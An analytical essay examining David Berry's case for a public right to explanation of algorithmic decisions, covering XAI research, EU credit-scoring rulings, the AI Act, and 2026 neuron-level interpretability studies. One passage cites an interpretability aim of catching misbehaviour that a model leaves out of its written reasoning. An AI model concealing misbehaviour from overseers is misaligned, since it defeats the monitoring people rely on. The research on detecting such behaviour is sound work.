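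Understandability is the least developed part of Berry's argument. He gives it one paragraph in the article and then breaks off for lack of time. He never interprets an actual algorithm, so readers can't tell what his method would find that a good investigative journalist would miss.

Some XAI researchers have taken Berry's idea of process further than he has. In *Mind the Gap!*, Keenan and Sokol (2023), a lawyer and a computer scientist, write that XAI "is not simply a technological challenge". Their field took up counterfactuals after social scientists found that people like explanations that contrast one outcome with another, but it mostly neglected another finding, that people want to question whoever is explaining. Keenan and Sokol want explanation to be a two-way exchange, and they mention early systems that let users customise the counterfactuals they receive. This weakens Berry's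 picture of a field interested only in products. But these exchanges mainly involve one user and one system, and a group of citizens questioning a bank about its policy would need something else.

### Transparency, observability and interpretability

Berry relates explainability to some similar ideas. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. In the loan illustration, these would be knowing the lending rule, how the programmers wrote it, and whether the computer read €3,400 as €340 that morning.

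Berry writes that he wants to "add" a social right to explanation to Creel's list. This is odd because the list consists of kinds of knowledge, and a right is a claim against somebody. Creel is also concerned with skilled users such as physicists, and sets aside corporate secrecy and information that laypeople cannot follow, the two problems that Berry's right addresses. The right therefore makes more sense as a way of saying who may demand Creel's kinds of knowledge, and from whom.

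Berry is less fair to observability. Rieder and Hofmann (2020), in *Towards platform observability*, argue that nobody can understand a platform such as YouTube just by looking inside it, because its behaviour depends on several programs and millions of users, and keeps changing. They want researchers, journalists and civil society groups, as well as regulators, to have continuous access to data in the public interest. Berry calls this "an administrative concept" and treats only explainability as a form of critique.

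But one of Rieder and Hofmann's examples comes about as close to an explanatory public as anything in this literature. Before the German election of 2017, 4,500 volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded what Google showed them when they searched for parties and candidates. Organisers later used the same approach to examine SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. Rieder and Hofmann also describe how such work could continue under a legal framework, which Berry doesn't do for his walk. *Outside the Black Box* later found new observability policies in the EU's Digital Services Act.

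Berry says that interpretability is closer to his own idea, because it helps people understand models. He cites Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), but Lipton complains there that researchers use the word to mean different and sometimes conflicting things. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) summarises Lipton as saying that transparency concerns how a model works, while post-hoc explanation concerns what else people can learn from it. Berry's walk belongs with transparency and the counterfactuals he dislikes belong with post-hoc explanation, so interpretability includes both the approach he favours and the one he criticises.

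### Whether software weakens the ability to follow an explanation

Infrasomatization is Berry's name for a third relation between bodies and tools. Biologists and economists had already distinguished endosomatic organs, such as claws and shells, from exosomatic ones, the tools that people make. Berry adds infrastructures built from software, data and other infrastructures, which are always ready for use and shape how people think and act. One of his examples is Amazon's cloud service, which the company built for internal use and then sold to other companies, including competitors. The service improves with use and becomes more expensive for customers to leave.

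In the article, Berry admits that his view of software as a threat to explanatory thought creates a problem for his own proposal. The people who most need explanations may struggle to follow them and may need visualisation software, in which case they would depend on more computation to understand the computation that weakened them.

Berry's evidence for the weakening is poor. He quotes the writer Nicholas Carr, who had "an uncomfortable sense" that the internet was changing his mind, but this is one person's impression. He cites the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who argues that the industry has an interest in changing how people think, but this doesn't show that it has succeeded. His most concrete case is Cambridge Analytica, a company that used Facebook data to try to influence voters. Berry first says that the efficacy of its techniques "remains contested", but later treats the scandal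 as having "demonstrated" that software makes human reason susceptible to propaganda. He describes no study that compares people's ability to follow an explanation before and after they came to rely on such systems.

Berry calls the discussion "largely speculative", but elsewhere in the article he writes that people's capacity to notice algorithms at work is "impaired, if not destroyed". If that capacity were destroyed, no explanatory public could form, so his political argument depends on it being only impaired.

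Robbins cites a 2024 experiment in which people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning had to make classifications. Some received explanations from SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input contributed to a result. The explanations confused them, and they did no better than the others. If experts struggle with these explanations, citizens will probably need help with them too, whether or not search engines have damaged anyone's concentration.

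### Replies from 2024 and 2025

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends methods that explain a model's results after the fact and only approximately. Science often advances through simplifications, and Oh argues that an approximate explanation can give real understanding if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests. In the main example, researchers trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Explanation methods showed that the best model relied on nerve structures and on cells other than the insulin-producing ones usually studied. They also highlighted fat cells unusually close to the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers turned such observations into measurements and checked them statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass.

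This is a good answer to the claim that a "good enough" explanation must be a deception, but it applies poorly to the refused loan. The diabetes researchers wanted to understand the tissue and could check the explanation against it, whereas the loan applicant wants to understand the lender and usually has no access to its model. Oh restricts the defence to science and to models that researchers can inspect, and leaves ethical questions aside. Oh also acknowledges a proof that methods such as SHAP can do no better than guessing at how a model behaves.

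Robbins accepts that explanations can suggest hypotheses to scientists but denies that XAI has any ethical value. An explanation adds nothing ethically when someone can check the result independently, as a biopsy checks a diagnosis of skin cancer. No such check exists when software picks the "best" candidate for a job, so people need to argue about the criteria. An XAI method only translates patterns that humans cannot read, so nobody can tell whether the translation is right. Robbins concludes that institutions should avoid black-box models wherever they need to interpret the result.

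That is a harsher criticism of XAI than any Berry makes, and it supports Berry's view that the criteria matter most. But Robbins too quickly dismisses the need to explain results that people can check. One of his examples is face recognition, where an officer can check a match against the person's identity card. The card would clear each of the hundred innocent people in Berry's crowd, but the public would still want to know why the police were stopping them.

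In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, the legal scholars Slosser and Olsen (2025) draw on administrative law. Like Lazar, they think a public authority can explain its decision whatever went on in an official's mind, because the explanation it owes is the decision's legal justification. If an AI system can give justifying reasons as good as a human's, it can plausibly meet the legal standard without anyone examining its internal workings.

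Berry should welcome half of this, because it makes the institution answerable rather than the machine. The other half is a problem for him, because nobody would need to follow the steps that led to a decision. Slosser and Olsen hold that only the quality of the reasons matters. But a welfare office with some legal discretion could use software that writes a respectable justification for every refusal while refusing foreigners more often than citizens in the same position. Each letter might be acceptable on its own, so to find the discrimination, someone has to know what made the difference between one case and another. Human officials can hide such a pattern too, but an auditor with access to the software can change an applicant's nationality, run the case again and see whether the decision changes. When a regulator or a citizens' group runs this counterfactual test, the burden of change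 falls on the office.

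## Court rulings and language models test the argument, 2023 to 2026

An auditor can run that test only if the office or its software supplier must cooperate. Until 2023, it was unclear how much cooperation the GDPR required. Two disputes over credit scores then reached the EU's Court of Justice.

### Two credit scores in court

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had turned down an applicant, OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that machines make alone. SCHUFA could therefore say that it produced scores and decided nothing, while the lender could say that it made the decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score.

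The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if SCHUFA's clients give it "a determining role" in granting credit. According to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the GDPR prohibits such scoring in principle, and the German judges had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. This was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. But the Court did not decide what a credit bureau has to tell the person it scores.

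That question came up in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that rated her very creditworthy, which could hardly explain the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing more. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

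The Court answered that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had in 2017, that people cannot contest a decision they do not understand. It also used Recital 71 to interpret the binding article, roughly as Berry's endnote had said a recital could be used. His legal claim has therefore held up better than his argument for it.

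The judgment is fairly specific about what counts as an explanation:

- A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The complexity of the system is no excuse.
- The Vienna court may find it sufficient if the agency tells her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.
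- If the agency's real assessment differed from the flattering score it sent her, it must explain the difference.

Berry would welcome the first point's rejection of a formula as an explanation, since a formula is a typical explanatory product. Its rejection of a written record of every step is awkward for him, because his "walk" would become such a record if a company simply sent it to the applicant. The third point allows the counterfactual explanation he attacked. CK might learn that she would have got the phone if she had lived at a different address or been ten years older. That would give her grounds for complaint, but the judgment does not oblige the agency to say why an address should matter for a €10 contract.

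Still, the Court treats explanation as part of a process. It says the information is mainly meant to let people state their view and contest the decision, so an explanation that leaves CK unable to do so has failed. But the dispute is between one customer and one company, and it can be very slow. CK won in 2019, and more than five years passed before the Court told the Vienna court what her victory meant. Edwards and Veale's warning about the burden on individuals looks well founded.

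The ruling supports Berry's argument more strongly on trade secrets. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a company's secrets. The Court held that member states may not settle the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. Secrecy was the kind of opacity that concerned Berry most, and companies can no longer withhold information just by claiming it. But the authority or court examines the information on behalf of one complainant. An expert in Vienna had wanted CK to see other people's scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the agency's account. Under the ruling, any protected data about those people must first go to the authority or court, which decides how much of it she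 may see.

The wider public benefits only indirectly. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the ruling, so one customer's case may change how a whole industry answers requests. The GDPR also permits people to pool the explanations they receive, though it does nothing to organise this. Much as the volunteers who examined SCHUFA pooled their data, people could collect a few thousand explanations and work out which facts count against an applicant.

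Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right. People can ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Article 86 applies even when a human makes the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 does not. It also makes the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, responsible for the explanation, whereas Berry did not specify in his chapter who should be.

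But only the person affected can invoke Article 86. The Act offers publics more through a register of high-risk systems that anyone can consult, where a resident might at least learn that her city uses such software. All this was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the obligations on high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations but depends on the same list of uses, so anyone who wants to rely on it would first need to check which date applies.

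### From code to vectors

By the time of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, Berry was mainly writing about a different kind of software, AI systems that generate text, images and other cultural material. In his 2025 article on synthetic media, he argues that people can no longer tell this material from human work and that it is changing what they mean by authenticity. He calls this situation the "algorithmic condition", and thinks the boundary between a person's own consciousness and a synthetic one is becoming porous.

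In *Vector Theory*, a February 2026 blog post, Berry turns to how AI models compute. Critics of software, including Berry himself, had assumed that beneath it was code that someone could in principle read. He thinks AI models have made that assumption obsolete.

1. **Words become positions.** A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a map. One OpenAI model that Berry mentions uses 1,536, so its "map" has 1,536 dimensions.
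2. **Similarity takes the place of definition.** A dictionary states what "justice" means. A model records where the word lies in relation to "fairness", "law" and "revenge". One common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors *a* and *b* by the formula (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). Suppose "loan" is at (3, 4), "credit" at (4, 3) and "banana" at (4, −3). Loan and credit score 24/25, or 0.96, while loan and banana score 0.
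3. **The training texts settle the positions.** Berry's example is "Iranian", which can end up near "terrorism" and "sanctions" because the media put them together, without any engineer having chosen it.
4. **The model generates text by probability.** It calculates which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a false answer comes out of the same procedure as a true one.
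5. **Weights do the work.** These are the billions of numbers that training has set. A programmer can read a rule such as "refuse anyone who earns less than €3,000", but no single weight states anything of the kind.

Berry concludes that "there is nothing to read" in the weights. A computer can calculate with them, but he calls them "asemantic", or without meaning of their own.

Some of this is overstated. Berry writes that a model treats two ideas as "true" relative to each other when their vectors point in roughly the same direction. But "guilty" and "innocent" turn up in much the same sentences, so a model may well place them close together, and they are hardly compatible. (He adds in a note that he is describing a stand-in for compatibility, not a theory of truth.)

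Berry's boldest claim is that the opacity of these models is "ontological" and not merely "epistemic". Epistemic opacity is ignorance that better methods could cure, whereas ontological opacity would mean that the model contains no encoded knowledge to decode. He argues for this on the grounds that nobody can predict when a model will make something up or refuse a request. But that is evidence of ignorance, which we would also expect if the opacity were only epistemic. He also wavers, writing in a note that the weights resist symbolic description "for now", which suggests that the opacity may not be permanent.

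Berry contrasts "slot machine cognition" with "printing press cognition". A gambler cannot see how a slot machine works and falls back on lucky habits, and Berry thinks people who try one prompt after another are doing something similar. Someone with printing press cognition can trace a claim to its source and hold somebody accountable for it, which Berry thinks democratic life needs. This ability is close to the "capacity for explanatory thought" he wrote about in 2021, but he now sees language models as the threat to it.

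### Is there really nothing to read?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. Berry grants that it has produced insights, but says it tends to find isolated circuits rather than what a model knows as a whole. He also distrusts the people doing it, and writes that when Anthropic or Google study their own models, this is "capital developing better instrumentation for its own infrastructure". He leaves open whether the field could become a critical practice that makes models accountable.

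Within ten months of his post, the technical half of this judgement was in doubt. The debate concerns neurons, small units inside a network that each output a number. Researchers had largely given up trying to interpret them one by one, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original examples. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied, even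 by its most generous measure. He calls the essay a "working hypothesis" and says the exact figure depends on what counts as a single job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it concerns the Gospel writer. The contexts that activate this neuron seem unrelated, but its effect on the output is simple. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a model spreads a fact over many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is hard to reconcile with Berry's view that models contain no knowledge anyone could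 decode.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A label is therefore stronger evidence if it predicts something than if it only sounds right. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested their labels this way in Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Given only a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

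Even so, understanding a model's parts does not make its decisions understandable. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the layers they tested with little harm to the model, but this still left 320 neurons per layer active on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats this kind of measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. In a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood, and Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

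The claim that there is "nothing to read" in the parts of a model looks wrong, but Berry's more modest remark about isolated circuits is fairly well supported. The remaining opacity seems to come more from scale than from the nature of weights.

Berry's political questions do not depend on how this turns out. If researchers traced a welfare refusal to neurons that respond to foreign surnames, the claimant would want to know, but whether she found out would depend on who did the tracing and for whom. The evidence on who can do this work is mixed. Goodfire and Anthropic are companies, as Berry would expect, but the models in these studies are open ones that outsiders can download, so inneratom-ai could publish a check on Goodfire's numbers 18 days after they appeared. Outsiders also do original work. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the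 Neuron Basis*, had already traced circuits through individual neurons, with public code from the research lab Transluce.

testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but says that nobody outside knows whether the techniques carry over to models whose design is secret, which include the leading commercial ones. For those models, the public mostly has the companies' own reports. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards uses that help with safety now. One aim is to catch misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Another is "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". Public communication goes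 beyond making the infrastructure run better, so Berry's description is too narrow. But the company still chooses which incidents to explain, and an outsider without access to the model cannot repeat the analysis.

### Walking around the model

If a language model made the decision, the public "walk" Berry proposed in 2021 could not continue inside the model if he is right about the weights. It could if Cammarata is right, but citizens would need experts and other AI systems to guide them, since Goodfire used AI agents to write its descriptions. *Vector Theory* does not cite the 2021 chapter or mention this problem.

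Berry calls for a "political economy of the manifold", meaning the space of positions that a model has learned. It would examine, among other things, who owns the computing power, who labels the data and for what pay, who holds rights over the weights, and who gets access on what terms. He intends this as a research programme for critics. It could also give a public that cannot trace a decision through the weights another way to examine the system, though this is an inference from his list, not his proposal.

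If a welfare office used a language model to assess claims, a public hearing could ask what instructions the office gives the model, which company can change the model and whether the office would notice, what examples the company used to train it, and whether a caseworker has ever overruled it. People can answer these questions without examining the model's internal workings. Berry writes that in such systems responsibility "dissolves into the field", but his own account of training suggests otherwise. He describes companies choosing which texts to include and paying workers to mark some outputs as acceptable and others not, and people at those companies made these decisions.

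This route cannot show why the model refused one particular claimant. An auditor could still test the effect of changing her nationality, but would have to run both versions many times because the model can answer the same question differently each time. If it refused the foreign claimant in 70 of 200 runs and an otherwise identical citizen in 40 of 200, the office would have to explain the difference, even if no one could interpret the model's weights.

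The law is stricter on the office than Berry's theory might suggest. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, complexity does not excuse anyone from explaining a fully automated decision. If nobody can say which of the claimant's data the model used and on what principles, the office cannot defend itself by saying the model was unreadable. It would have to use something other than that model, as Selbst and Powles argued in 2017.

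Berry's 2026 university profile presents vector theory as his current research programme, but he still writes there of his interest in the possibility of "explainability and interpretability as practices of critical reason". He does not describe, in either the profile or *Vector Theory*, how a group of citizens would apply these practices to a language model.
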